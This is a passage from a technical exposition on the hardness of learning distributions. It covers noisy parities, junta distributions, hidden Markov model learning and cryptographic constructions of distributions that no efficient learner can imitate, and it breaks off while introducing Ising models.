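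Most of the evidence for the assumption comes from coding theory. To protect a message from errors, a sender can transmit the parities of many random subsets of its bits. The receiver knows the subsets, but some of the parities arrive wrong. Recovering the message is the noisy parity problem with the message in the role of S, and it is known as decoding a random linear code. Coding theorists already called this problem long-standing when Kearns and colleagues wrote in 1994. According to *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026), cryptographers build public-key schemes on the presumed hardness of LPN, so they have a strong incentive to look for faster attacks.

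Other learning problems would also become easier if LPN did. Beretta (2025) recounts in *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* that Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami reduced several well-studied problems to LPN, including learning rules that are an OR of ANDs. They also showed that parities with random errors are as hard to learn as parities with errors chosen by an adversary, which *On Learning Finite-State Quantum Sources* (2009) uses as evidence that LPN is hard. Every learner limited to approximate averages over the samples provably fails on parities.

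Experts also conjecture that LPN is hard for quantum computers. The quadratic residue assumption behind the hidden coin would fail against a large quantum computer, which could factor N. No one has proved that LPN is hard, and the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm shows that the obvious attack on a problem like this isn't necessarily the best.

### A good evaluator reveals the subset

As with other labelled examples, anyone with an evaluator for noisy parities can predict the parity of a new x by picking whichever ending, 0 or 1, the evaluator gives the higher probability. Kearns and colleagues proved that these predictions are nearly always right if the evaluator is good enough.

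The proof bounds how often the evaluator can prefer the wrong ending. The right ending has probability 0.9 given x. If the evaluator ranks the endings wrongly, it gives the right one at most 0.5. The KL divergence of the last bit is then at least the divergence of a fair coin from the true 0.9/0.1 split, which is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits. The divergence over whole strings is at least the average of these last-bit divergences, so

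$$\text{fraction of } x \text{ ranked wrongly}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{1-H(\eta)}.$$

An evaluator within 0.01 bits of the target is therefore wrong on at most 1.9% of strings. Nietner makes the same argument with total variation distance.

A predictor this accurate can also be used to find S. Beretta's procedure takes a random x, flips bit j, and checks whether the predicted parity changes. If S = {1, 3}, flipping bit 1 of 1011 changes the parity, but flipping bit 2 doesn't. Each of the two predictions is wrong at most 1.9% of the time, so a majority vote over many random x shows whether j is in S. An efficient learner that produced good evaluators would therefore solve LPN. Because a small automaton can emit noisy parities, Kearns and colleagues concluded that automata are hard to learn with an evaluator.

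A learner can use a theorem of Goldreich and Levin to turn any predictor that beats guessing by a fixed margin into a short list of candidate subsets, then check the candidates on fresh samples. Doron-Arad and colleagues therefore state the LPN assumption as the claim that no efficient algorithm predicts the parity even slightly better than chance. By the formula above, an evaluator within 0.25 bits of the target ranks at most 47% of strings wrongly, so even one this inaccurate would break the assumption.

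An evaluator that has no information about S and gives both endings equal probability is 0.531 bits from the target. Averaged over the 1,001 bits of a string, the gap is only 0.0005 bits per predicted bit. A network trained to predict the next bit could therefore have an average loss very close to the best possible without having learned anything about S.

### Whether a generator can be learned is open

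The proof for evaluators doesn't work for a generator, which produces x itself. The chance that it produces a given 1,000-bit string is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and running it many times doesn't help, because this only gives more noisy examples like those the learner started with.

Looking inside the generator may not reveal the label of a chosen x. The obvious generator copies n of its random bits to the output and appends their noisy parity, so feeding it x in place of those bits would reveal the label. But *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (2020) points out that a generator could first apply any permutation to its random inputs and still produce exactly the same distribution. Making that generator output a particular x would require inverting the permutation, which may be intractable.

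The trick that worked for the hidden coin, making new strings out of old ones, doesn't produce a good generator here. Adding two stored examples gives a new example with noise 0.18, but a million stored examples have only about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, a negligible fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values of x. To get as many combinations as there are values of x, we have to add at least 66 examples at a time, and the labels of those sums are right only 50.00002% of the time. The result is no better than random bits, which are at total variation distance 0.4 from the target.

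In an intermediate task, the learner must produce a program that receives x and samples the last bit. This is as hard as learning an evaluator, since one could run the program a hundred times on the same x and take the majority. The hardness result of Doron-Arad and colleagues for token generators applies to this kind of task, and it covers every efficient program that samples the answer to a prompt.

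Nobody seems to have published a proof that learning to generate whole strings is hard for noisy parities, or an efficient algorithm for doing it. In 1994, Kearns and colleagues proved hardness of learning a generator only for the class of all distributions that polynomial-size circuits can produce. Nietner studies physical systems that can produce noisy parities, and says explicitly that the LPN argument doesn't rule out learning a generator. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) reviews the classes for which learning to sample is known to be hard, and noisy parities aren't among them.

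Risteski and Vuong's hard distributions and the hardness result in *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) both use digital signatures. A working generator for those distributions would forge signatures, but generating a fresh noisy parity example doesn't break any cryptographic assumption. A hardness proof for noisy parities would therefore have to extract something from the generator's code or find a different contradiction.

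### Junta distributions

Beretta shows that learning noisy parities, which may look contrived, is equivalent to a much more natural problem, learning a distribution in which most of the bits are irrelevant. In a k-junta distribution over n-bit strings, the probability of a string depends on only k of its bits. The learner doesn't know which k bits matter or how they determine the probability.

One direction of the equivalence has a short proof. Suppose we keep only the noisy parity samples with label 0 and delete the labels. In the four-bit example, 90% of the remaining strings have even parity on {1, 3}, so each of the eight even strings has probability 0.9/8 = 0.1125 and each of the eight odd strings has probability 0.1/8 = 0.0125. This is a 2-junta distribution. An evaluator for it distinguishes even strings from odd ones, so the bit-flipping procedure can then find the subset.

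The converse uses the fact that any function of k bits is a weighted sum of the parities of their 2ᵏ subsets. Beretta's reduction picks slightly more than k random strings and adds a random combination of them to each sample. This preserves the weight of each parity that is 0 on every chosen string and sets the other weights to zero. With probability of order 2⁻ᵏ, a given parity is the only one left, and the result is a noisy parity distribution without labels.

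To create labels, the reduction guesses a position j in the surviving subset, flips bit j of each string with probability 1/2, and labels each string by whether its bit was flipped. If the guess is right, a flip always reverses the parity, so the label is a noisy parity of the new string. If the guess is wrong, the label is a random bit unrelated to the parity. The reduction tries all n positions, so at least one guess is right, and an LPN algorithm can then recover the subset from the labeled strings. Repeating this process enough times recovers every parity with a significant weight.

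The two problems therefore take the same time up to factors polynomial in n and 2ᵏ. The parities in this equivalence also depend on k bits, but their noise rate is 1/2 − 2^(−O(k)), far above 0.1, because the surviving parity can have a very small weight. Parities with this much noise are probably harder to learn. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) assume that at noise rate 1/2 − δ the computing time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ, although the number of samples needed grows only as 1/δ².

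Beretta also gives an algorithm for learning juntas that uses close to the minimum number of samples. For n = 1000, k = 10 and a total variation error of 0.1, its bound is about a million samples, up to constant factors, but its running time grows as nᵏ, which is 10³⁰ here. Because of the equivalence, a much faster algorithm would be a breakthrough on LPN. For fixed k the running time is polynomial in n, so junta distributions are hard in the formal sense only if k grows with n. Beretta's learners output evaluators, so the equivalence doesn't settle the question about generators. The equivalence also assumes passive samples. A learner who can fix some bits and sample the others needs exponentially less time.

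## When can hidden Markov models be learned from their output?

A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random among a fixed set of states that an observer cannot see, and emits a symbol from each state it visits. Engineers have used HMMs for decades to model speech, text and DNA. An HMM is much simpler than a language model, but a fairly small one can emit noisy parities, so the class as a whole is hard to learn from passive samples. Many HMMs are still easy to learn, mostly those whose output keeps giving information about the hidden state.

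### Transition and emission tables

A transition table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and an emission table gives the probability that each state emits each symbol. Here are both for an HMM with two states and two symbols.

| | Moves to A | Moves to B | Emits 0 | Emits 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| State B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

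Suppose the model starts in A or B with equal probability. To find the probability of the string 01, a program keeps a running total for each state. Emitting 0 leaves 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B. After the move, A has 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.39 and B has 0.16. Emitting 1 multiplies these totals by 0.2 and 0.7, so the string has probability 0.078 + 0.112 = 0.19. With m states, each symbol takes about m² multiplications. A learner has to find an evaluator without seeing the transition and emission probabilities.

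### A small machine that emits noisy parities

Kearns and colleagues built their hard example from a probabilistic automaton, a close relative of the HMM that emits a symbol with each move instead of from each state. Its states form two tracks, the 0-track and the 1-track, with one state per position in each. The machine emits n fair random bits. It switches tracks only when it emits a 1 at a position in the secret subset S, so the track records the parity of the bits in S so far. At the end, the machine emits the number of its track with probability 0.9 and the other bit with probability 0.1.

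With S = {1, 3} and the bits 1011, the machine switches to the 1-track at position 1 and back to the 0-track at position 3. The bits at positions 2 and 4 have no effect. It finishes in the 0-track, so the last bit is 0 with probability 0.9.

The automaton needs only about 2n states, or about 2,000 for a string of 1,000 random bits. A good evaluator for its output reveals S, so under the LPN assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn an evaluator for small automata from passive samples, even with a two-symbol alphabet.

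In an HMM, the state alone determines what the model can emit, so the state has to include the current bit as well as the running parity. This takes four states per position, or about 4n in total, according to *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*.

Anyone who knows S can follow the machine's state exactly, because the emitted bits determine every switch. The learner doesn't know which positions cause a switch, and the bits before the last one give no information about this, because both tracks emit fair coin flips until the last step.

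### When the hypothesis must be an automaton

An earlier hardness result, from Abe and Warmuth's *On the Computational Complexity of Approximating Distributions by Probabilistic Automata* (1990), concerns a learner that sees strings from an arbitrary source and must return an automaton of a given size that is close to the best automaton of that size for the source.

They found that the number of examples needed grows only linearly with the number of transition probabilities, apart from logarithmic factors. *On Learning Finite-State Quantum Sources* adapts their argument to simple quantum machines. It covers the class with a finite list of machines and picks the one with the lowest log loss on the sample. To avoid infinite losses, the proof first raises the probability of every symbol to at least a small minimum.

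Finding the best automaton takes much more computation. Abe and Warmuth show that, even for a fixed number of states, no training algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the alphabet unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, randomized algorithms could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most experts doubt. They prove their result by showing that it is hard to find, even approximately, the two-state automaton that gives a single string the highest probability.

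RP ≠ NP is a safer assumption than LPN, but the hardness result it gives is weaker, since a learner might get around it by returning some other kind of program. Someone copying a model can use any program that works. The result of Kearns and colleagues still applies to them, because it covers every efficient evaluator and assumes that the source is a small automaton.

### Full-rank tables

The parity machine's next state depends on the running parity but not on the bit it has just emitted, so the states "parity 0, bit 0" and "parity 0, bit 1" have identical rows in the transition table. The four states at a position therefore have only two distinct rows, which gives the table rank 2 instead of 4 and a determinant of zero.

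Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, attribute the hardness to such tables. They prove that an efficient algorithm can learn an HMM if all its tables are square, their determinants are no smaller than some inverse polynomial in n, and no state is too rare. The algorithm returns the tables themselves, up to the names of the states.

It uses a calculation due to Chang, which we can try on the two-state example. Once the second state is fixed, the first three symbols are independent of one another. The learner counts how often each pair of first and third symbols occurs, and how often it occurs with a 0 in between. With unlimited data, the two tables of frequencies would be

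$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.3565&0.2360\\0.1935&0.2140\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.2532&0.1308\\0.1068&0.0842\end{pmatrix},$$

where the columns correspond to the first symbol and the rows to the third. The eigenvalues of M₀M⁻¹ are 0.8 and 0.3, exactly the probabilities with which A and B emit a 0. The eigenvectors show how each state predicts the third symbol. If either table of the HMM had determinant zero, M would have no inverse and the calculation would fail.

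### The spectral algorithm

The calculation above needs as many symbols as states. Text has a large vocabulary, so a practical method should also handle an HMM with many more symbols than states. *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2008) gives a simpler algorithm that does this. It uses predictions of the next symbol in place of the hidden state and doesn't recover the tables.

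In the example, an observer who gives state A probability a should expect a 0 with probability 0.3 + 0.5a. This prediction determines a, so the learner can work with predictions alone. Observing a symbol changes the predictions by a linear map, which can be written as a matrix.

The learner finds the matrix for the symbol 0 from the frequencies of pairs and triples. If the first symbol is 0, the pairs 00 and 01 have probabilities (0.36, 0.19), and the triples 000 and 001 have (0.2532, 0.1068). If the first symbol is 1, the corresponding vectors are (0.215, 0.235) and (0.1308, 0.0842). Only one matrix turns both pair vectors into the triple vectors:

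$$B_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.792&-0.168\\0.208&0.168\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first symbol has probabilities (0.55, 0.45). Multiplying this vector by B₀ three times gives a vector whose first entry, 0.1826, is the probability of 0000. With B₀ and the matrix for the symbol 1, the learner can compute the probability of a string of any length, although it has only counted triples. B₀ contains a negative number, so it isn't a table of probabilities. Hsu and colleagues note that when the frequencies are estimated, the algorithm may return probabilities below 0 or above 1.

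Even when there are more symbols than states, the predictions vary in only m dimensions, where m is the number of states. The algorithm finds these dimensions with a singular value decomposition of the table of pair frequencies and does the remaining calculations within them. The decomposition takes most of the computing time.

The guarantee requires both tables to have rank m and every state to have a positive starting probability. To learn the distribution of strings of length t with total variation distance at most ε/2, the learner needs a number of samples of order

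$$\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{m}{\sigma_O^2\,\sigma_P^4}+\frac{m\,d_0}{\sigma_O^2\,\sigma_P^2}\right)\log\frac1\delta.$$

Here σ_O and σ_P are the smallest nonzero singular values of the emission table and the table of pair frequencies. They are small when two states, or mixtures of states, are nearly indistinguishable. Halving σ_P multiplies the first term by 16. The vocabulary size enters only through d₀, the number of symbols that account for nearly all of the output. This helps with text because most words are rare. The method also works when the source is only close to an HMM, but the error grows with the mismatch.

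The algorithm can replace single symbols with blocks of consecutive symbols, which helps when two states emit the same symbols but are followed by different ones. This doesn't help with the parity machine, because the last bit looks random unless the block includes every position in S. The block therefore has to extend from the first position in S to the last bit. If S is spread across 1,000 positions, the table of block frequencies has around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows.

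### Observability, sparsity and random perturbation

Hsu and colleagues also bound the error in predicting the next symbol given everything before it. They use a condition that later work would call observability, which requires any disagreement about the hidden state to show up in predictions of the next symbol. In the two-state example, observers who are certain of A and of B expect a 0 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. For any two beliefs h and h′ about the state, the emission table O must satisfy

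$$\|O(h-h')\|_1\;\ge\;\gamma\,\|h-h'\|_1$$

for some γ > 0, where the double bars denote the sum of absolute values. New symbols then keep correcting a mistaken belief, so the average prediction error stays bounded however long the string becomes. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the length, but it grows as 1/γ⁴. The guarantee also assumes that every state can emit every symbol and then move to every state, each with probability at least α, and the cost grows at least as 1/α². In the example α = 0.02, which alone contributes a factor of 2,500. The parity machine isn't observable, because both tracks predict a fair coin flip until the last bit.

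A transition table is sparse if each state leads to only a few others. An HMM with 4,000 states has 16 million transition probabilities, but only 8,000 of them are nonzero if each state has two successors. Every state of the parity machine has at most two successors, so sparsity alone can't make learning efficient if LPN is hard. Sparsity has to be combined with another condition that lets the learner tell states apart. Sparsity in the secret subset, by contrast, can make learning feasible. If S is known to have three members out of 1,000 positions, a learner can test all 166 million candidates.

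Smoothed analysis assumes that small random changes make hard tables easy to learn. An adversary picks the tables, random noise slightly changes every entry, and the algorithm only has to succeed with high probability over the noise. Noise of size ρ almost always makes a square table full-rank and typically raises its smallest singular value to about ρ, ignoring factors that depend on m. The pair table is a product containing the emission table twice and the transition table once, so its smallest singular value may still be as small as ρ³. The first term in the bound above then grows as ρ⁻¹⁴, which is polynomial in 1/ρ but amounts to a factor of 10²⁸ when ρ = 0.01. The bound also assumes at least as many symbols as states. With two symbols and thousands of states, the emission table has rank at most 2 whatever the noise, so the learner must use blocks.

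Noise can make the parity machine easy to copy. Suppose the machine switches tracks by mistake with probability 1% at each of 1,000 positions. The last bit then agrees with the true parity less than a billionth more often than a coin flip would, so the output is almost exactly uniform and fair coin flips approximate it well. If the noise is tiny, however, the machine is as hard to learn as before. Mossel and Roch show this by mixing each table with a small multiple, n^(−τ), of the table that leaves the state unchanged. This makes the tables full-rank, but it affects a string only with probability of order n^(1−τ). With n = 1,000 and τ = 5, a learner would need around 10¹² strings to notice any difference from an ordinary noisy parity source.

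### Prediction from recent symbols only

All these methods try to learn the whole distribution. Predicting the next symbol well on average is much easier, and it requires no condition on the tables. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, prove that a predictor can ignore everything except the most recent symbols. For an HMM with m states, the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols has an average KL divergence of at most

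$$\frac{\log_2 m}{\ell}\ \text{bits per symbol}$$

from the best predictor that knows the HMM and sees the entire past.

The proof bounds the total loss from ignoring earlier symbols. An HMM's past affects its future only through the current state, and one of m states carries at most log₂ m bits of information. Consider a predictor that uses only the symbols after some starting point. Whenever it does worse than a predictor that also uses the earlier past, the new symbols carry information about that past, which it can use in later predictions. Its excess losses over the next ℓ symbols therefore add up to at most log₂ m bits. Throughout those ℓ symbols, a predictor that uses the last ℓ symbols has access to everything since the starting point, so it does at least as well.

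With 4,000 states, log₂ m is about 12, so a window of 120 symbols brings the average excess loss down to 0.1 bits. The bound holds no matter how long the HMM's memory is. For example, if an HMM repeats a fixed string of a million bits forever, its starting position affects every later output, but a short window is enough to work out the current position and predict the next bit. Sharan and colleagues prove the same bound for any source, with log₂ m replaced by the mutual information between past and future, the number of bits that each reveals about the other.

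A learner can approximate the best short-window predictor by finding earlier occurrences of the last ℓ symbols and counting what came next. This takes a lot of data because an alphabet of d symbols has d^ℓ possible windows. A binary window of length 120, for example, has about 10³⁶ possible values. For a fixed alphabet and error ε, the number of windows is m^((log₂ d)/ε), which is polynomial in m. The hardness of learning HMMs therefore doesn't rule out efficient prediction with a fixed average error.

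Sharan and colleagues show that neither the window nor the data can be much smaller in general. If a source emits random bits and later repeats some of them, the repeats can't be predicted from a window that doesn't reach back to the originals. A learner with unlimited computing power needs only about as many samples as the HMM has parameters, roughly m² + md. But they also prove that for large alphabets, any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d needs on the order of d^(c·log m/ε) observations for some constant c, assuming it is hard to tell random constraints from constraints that have a hidden, nearly perfect solution. For small alphabets, they assume instead that noisy parities on about (log m)/ε bits are hard to learn. This bound is weaker, because the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm learns such parities somewhat faster than exhaustive search.

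These hard sources are also fragile, because corrupting a few bits destroys a parity. Sharan and colleagues therefore suggest, but don't prove, that sources that remain predictable when some symbols are corrupted might need far less data.

### How a low average loss hides a hard bit

The short-window predictor can have a small average error on the parity machine without learning anything about S. Like the evaluator that had no information about S, it can treat every bit as a fair coin flip. Its average error is then only about 0.0005 bits per token on strings of 1,000 random bits and a parity bit with noise 0.1.

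But given the first 1,000 bits, the original produces a last bit that matches the true parity 90% of the time, while a copy that predicts this way matches it 50% of the time. The short-window bound guarantees an average error below 0.0005 bits only for a window of more than 20,000 symbols, far longer than the string.

The same effect complicated the hardness proof of Sharan and colleagues. A source that ends with one hard symbol wouldn't work, since random guessing would be nearly optimal on average. They therefore add several noisy parities of the same random bits, each for a different subset. The HMM's state must store all of these parities at once, so each extra one roughly doubles the number of states. With 1,000 random bits, their construction has 4,003 states for one parity and about two million for ten. Even with ten, a predictor that ignores the parities loses only 0.005 bits per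 symbol more than the best predictor.

Sharan and colleagues conclude that average prediction error is a poor metric for training and evaluating models on tasks such as language, where distant context matters. They suggest scoring a model only at chosen positions, which they compare to testing it on question answering instead of next-word prediction. They also consider giving more credit for predicting less common symbols, but suspect that a model with only a short window might do well on that measure too.

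## Are there distributions that no efficient learner can imitate?

If learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard, no efficient learner can compute the probabilities of noisy parity strings, but a learner might still build a program that generates such strings. For some other distributions, built with cryptography, no efficient learner can do either.

Some distributions are impossible for an efficient learner to imitate because no small program produces them. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are large sets of strings that no small circuit can sample well. The best such a circuit can do is store as many members of the set as its size allows and output them. Someone copying an existing model doesn't face this problem, since the model is itself an efficient generator. The interesting targets have a small generator that no efficient learner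 can find from samples.

### One-way functions and what cryptographers build from them

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A program can compute f(x) in polynomial time, but any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. A chance is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/n^c as n, the length of x, grows. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, since nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist.

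A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from truly random bits. A generator that turns 128 bits into 256 can output at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a test with unlimited time could recognise its outputs. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to build such a generator from any one-way function.

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions f_k, one for each secret key k. In the version that Kearns and colleagues use, each f_k maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings. An attacker who doesn't know k asks for the values of f_k at inputs of its choice, then names a new input x. It receives f_k(x) and a random string, in random order, and has to say which is which. The family is pseudorandom if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than random guessing.

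Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build such a family from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. The function's key serves as the first seed. Each bit of x, in order, determines which half of the generator's output becomes the next seed. For x = 101, the program takes the right half, then the left, then the right. On 128-bit inputs, the function has 2¹²⁸ values, far too many to store, but computing any one of them takes only 128 runs of the generator.

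### A target that hides a pseudorandom function

Kearns and colleagues consider the class of all distributions that polynomial-size circuits can generate. They prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn this class, whether it has to output a generator or an evaluator.

A sample from each hard target in the proof is a random n-bit string x followed by f_k(x), where k is secret. Anyone who knows k can easily generate these samples and compute their probabilities, since a string has probability 2⁻ⁿ if its second half equals f_k applied to its first half, and 0 otherwise.

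Suppose an efficient learner could find a good generator for these targets. An attacker could then pass the exam as follows.

1. Pick random inputs x₁, …, x_m and ask for their values. Each input followed by its value is a sample from the target.
2. Run the learner on these samples to get a generator.
3. Run the generator once. Its output is an input x followed by a claimed value y.
4. If x is new, name it as the exam input. If one of the two strings that come back equals y, choose that one, and otherwise guess.

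If q is the probability that the generator outputs a correct pair with a new x, then the attacker passes with probability about 1/2 + q/2. The proof therefore only has to show that q isn't negligible.

The target emits a correct pair with a new x almost every time, because m samples cover a negligible fraction of the 2ⁿ inputs. So if the copy is within total variation distance ε of the target, q is at least about 1 − ε. Even a copy at distance 0.9 would emit correct new pairs about a tenth of the time, and the attacker would pass about 55% of exams.

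If an event is nearly certain under the target and has probability q under the copy, the KL divergence is at least about log₂(1/q) bits, so a copy within ℓ bits has q of at least about 2^(−ℓ). Kearns and colleagues obtain the slightly weaker bound 1/(5n2^ℓ). Either bound contradicts pseudorandomness as long as ℓ grows no faster than log n. Purely random output is n bits from the target, so it's hard to do much better than random output even in a weak sense. With n = 128, a copy within 10 bits would emit a new correct pair at least about once in a thousand runs, while a blind guess at the value is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

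A program that only replays its samples doesn't give the attacker the new x they need, but as with the hidden coin, it is also a very bad copy of the distribution.

The attacker can also use an evaluator to pass the exam, by checking which of the two strings is the more likely value for a random x.

This argument treats the learned generator as a black box, and it works even though the generator chooses x, because the attacker can name any new x in the exam. It doesn't carry over to noisy parities, where the generator could choose an x whose parity is easy to predict. The all-zero string, for example, has parity 0 for every secret subset.

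The hardness holds for typical keys because the key is chosen at random. The key must also be secret, and Risteski and Vuong point out that the learner's task becomes trivial if it has a circuit for f_k. They also note that no efficient test can tell this target from uniformly random strings, so whether such strings count as a good copy depends on how imitation is judged.

### Pseudorandom generators inside neural networks

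A pseudorandom generator is local if each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed. A small neural network with a few layers can compute such a function. Chen, Li, Li and Meka (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, use this fact to study generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained against a discriminator that is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data.

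Chen and colleagues show that if local pseudorandom generators exist, then for many natural continuous target distributions there is a generator network of constant depth and polynomial size whose output is far from the target. Yet no discriminator network of polynomial size can detect the difference, provided its output doesn't change too sharply with its input. They measure the gap in Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

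A generator can therefore achieve the best possible score in the training game without having learned the distribution. The result concerns the training criterion and doesn't by itself show that any distribution is hard to learn from samples.

### Hard classification implies hard generation

Xiao's theorem shows that an efficient algorithm for learning all small generators yields a learner for yes-or-no rules, as long as the inputs can be sampled efficiently. The proof uses the generator-learning algorithm twice. The first use treats each labelled example as a string and learns a circuit C that outputs similar labelled examples. C produces each input together with its label, so it doesn't label a given input.

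The second use is indirect. Kearns and colleagues' argument shows that an algorithm that can learn every small generator can also break every pseudorandom function, so if such an algorithm exists, one-way functions don't. Impagliazzo and Luby proved that without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert any efficient circuit by drawing a nearly random seed from those that produce a given output. The classifier labels a new input x by drawing many seeds for which C emits x and taking a majority vote of the labels that C attaches. This works even if the labels are noisy, because the vote approximates the best possible prediction for x.

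The theorem covers the class of all small circuits, and Xiao shows that it fails for some particular classes. Let f_k be a pseudorandom permutation, which is a pseudorandom function that sends different inputs to different outputs. Suppose that a source emits some of the bits of f_k(x), possibly with repeats, but not x itself. Predicting these bits from x is hard. But f_k(x) is uniformly random when x is, so its bits are independent fair coin flips. A generator therefore only has to learn which output positions repeat the same bit.

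The condition that inputs come from an efficient source also matters. Xiao describes a hypothetical world where programs can consult a certain black box. In that world, learning to generate is easy, but some rule is hard to learn on inputs that no efficient program can produce. Most known proof techniques would also work there, so dropping the condition would take a new kind of proof.

Blanc and colleagues give a more concrete reason to think that the condition helps learners. They conjecture that some large sets of strings are easy to recognise but impossible to sample efficiently except by storing members. If such a set exists, a rule could give pseudorandom labels to its strings and 0 to all others. An efficient source could produce only a limited number of strings from the set with significant probability, so a learner could memorise their labels. But if the inputs can come from anywhere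 in the set, the labels look random and learning is infeasible, provided that one-way functions exist.

### Learning to impersonate

If one-way functions exist, some distributions are hard to imitate. Researchers have also proved that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient learner can imitate almost anything that an efficient process produces.

Naor and Rothblum prove a version of this for a source that can change over time. Bob and Alice share a randomly chosen secret. Each of Bob's messages can depend on the secret, on private random choices and on everything that came before. Eve knows the programs that choose the secret and generate the messages, but not the secret. She watches the messages for as long as she likes, then has to predict the distribution of Bob's next message as well as Alice could, to within total variation distance ε and with probability at least 1 − δ.

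Suppose first that Eve has unlimited time. After each message, she works out how likely each possible secret is. If nearly all the plausible secrets predict nearly the same next message, she picks one at random and imitates Bob with it. If they disagree, the next message will tell her something about the secret. Naor and Rothblum show that it lowers her uncertainty, measured as entropy, by at least ε²δ/32 on average. Her uncertainty starts at no more than log |S|, where |S| is the number of possible secrets, so the disagreement can't go on forever. She succeeds within

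$$\frac{64\,\log|S|}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. For a 128-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, this is at most about 82 million.

Eve's calculation generally takes exponential time, but she can do it efficiently if one-way functions don't exist. The programs that choose the secret and write the messages together form an efficient function from random bits to the public history. Eve can then run this function backwards on the history she observed to get random bits that would produce it, including a secret drawn with the right probabilities.

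She also has to check whether the plausible secrets agree about the next message. She draws one plausible secret and simulates next messages, some from that secret and some from the average over all plausible secrets. She then uses a second backwards run to guess which source each message came from. If the guesses aren't noticeably better than chance for most of the secrets she draws, the secrets agree and she can stop watching.

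Eve needs to know Bob's program, but someone copying a model may not know how it works. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) suggested that this knowledge is unnecessary. It proposed a single algorithm, universal extrapolation, that would predict the output of any efficient source if one-way functions didn't exist, but it left out the details. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplied a definition and a proof.

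The proof replaces the unknown source with a randomly chosen program that runs for a limited time. Suppose that the source, including its secret, has a description of d bits. A random program begins with this description with probability 2^(−O(d)), so random programs produce any given string at least 2^(−O(d)) times as often as the source does. A learner that predicts as if the data came from a random program therefore loses at most O(d) bits more in total than one that knows the source. As with the short-window predictor for hidden Markov models, this bound doesn't grow with the number of samples, so the average extra loss over m samples is at most O(d)/m. If one-way functions don't exist, the learner can also make these predictions efficiently. It works backwards from the samples so far to find a random program that would have produced them, then runs that program to get the next sample.

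For a secret of s bits, this takes on the order of s/(ε²δ) samples, compared with s/(ε⁴δ²) for Naor and Rothblum's efficient learner. With s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about a million samples instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors. Naor and Rothblum had argued that Eve must use her knowledge of Bob's program to decide when to stop watching, since Bob might not use his secret until late in the conversation. Hirahara and Nanashima show that she can pick the moment at random, because such late uses of the secret can adversely affect only a small fraction of the rounds.

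### In what sense one-way functions are necessary and sufficient

Together, these results show that one-way functions exist if and only if there is an efficient way to choose a secret and produce samples from it such that every efficient learner fails to imitate the distribution of those samples for a significant fraction of secrets. These one-way functions only have to be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, because a learner counts as successful only if it works for all sufficiently large lengths.

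Hirahara and Nanashima consider learners whose performance is averaged over targets chosen by an efficient process. They prove that several other kinds of learning are possible in this setting under exactly the same condition. These include finding a nearly optimal rule for noisy labels, and predicting an unknown rule's labels slightly better than guessing when the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

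The equivalence is about typical targets, but a weaker assumption is enough to make a class hard to learn in the worst case. Xiao's argument uses one-way circuits. Every efficient attacker fails on some of these circuits, but different attackers may fail on different ones, and there might be no efficient way to find a circuit on which they all fail. In that case, every efficient learner would still fail to imitate some targets, but cryptographers couldn't use this hardness.

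Hirahara and Nanashima's learner also has a guarantee for individual secrets. Its running time grows exponentially with the secret's computational depth. A string has high computational depth if it has a short description but fast programs are very unlikely to print it. Efficient processes almost never produce such strings, so the learner is rarely slow on secrets that they generate.

Nobody has ruled out a world in which many practical problems are hard on average but one-way functions don't exist. Impagliazzo called this world Pessiland, since it would have neither fast algorithms for those problems nor secure cryptography. Hirahara and Nanashima describe it as "a wonderland for machine learning", because every efficient source would be learnable there. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, so the learning algorithms for Pessiland mainly show what a hardness proof has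 to assume.

### Ising models whose parameters are public

The pseudorandom target is easy to imitate once the learner knows f_k, and it looks more like a cipher than a natural source of data. More recent hardness results concern the Ising model, a standard model in physics and statistics. An Ising model gives each string x of N spins, each +1 or −1, a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac12\,x^{\top}Jx + h^{\top}x\Big).$$

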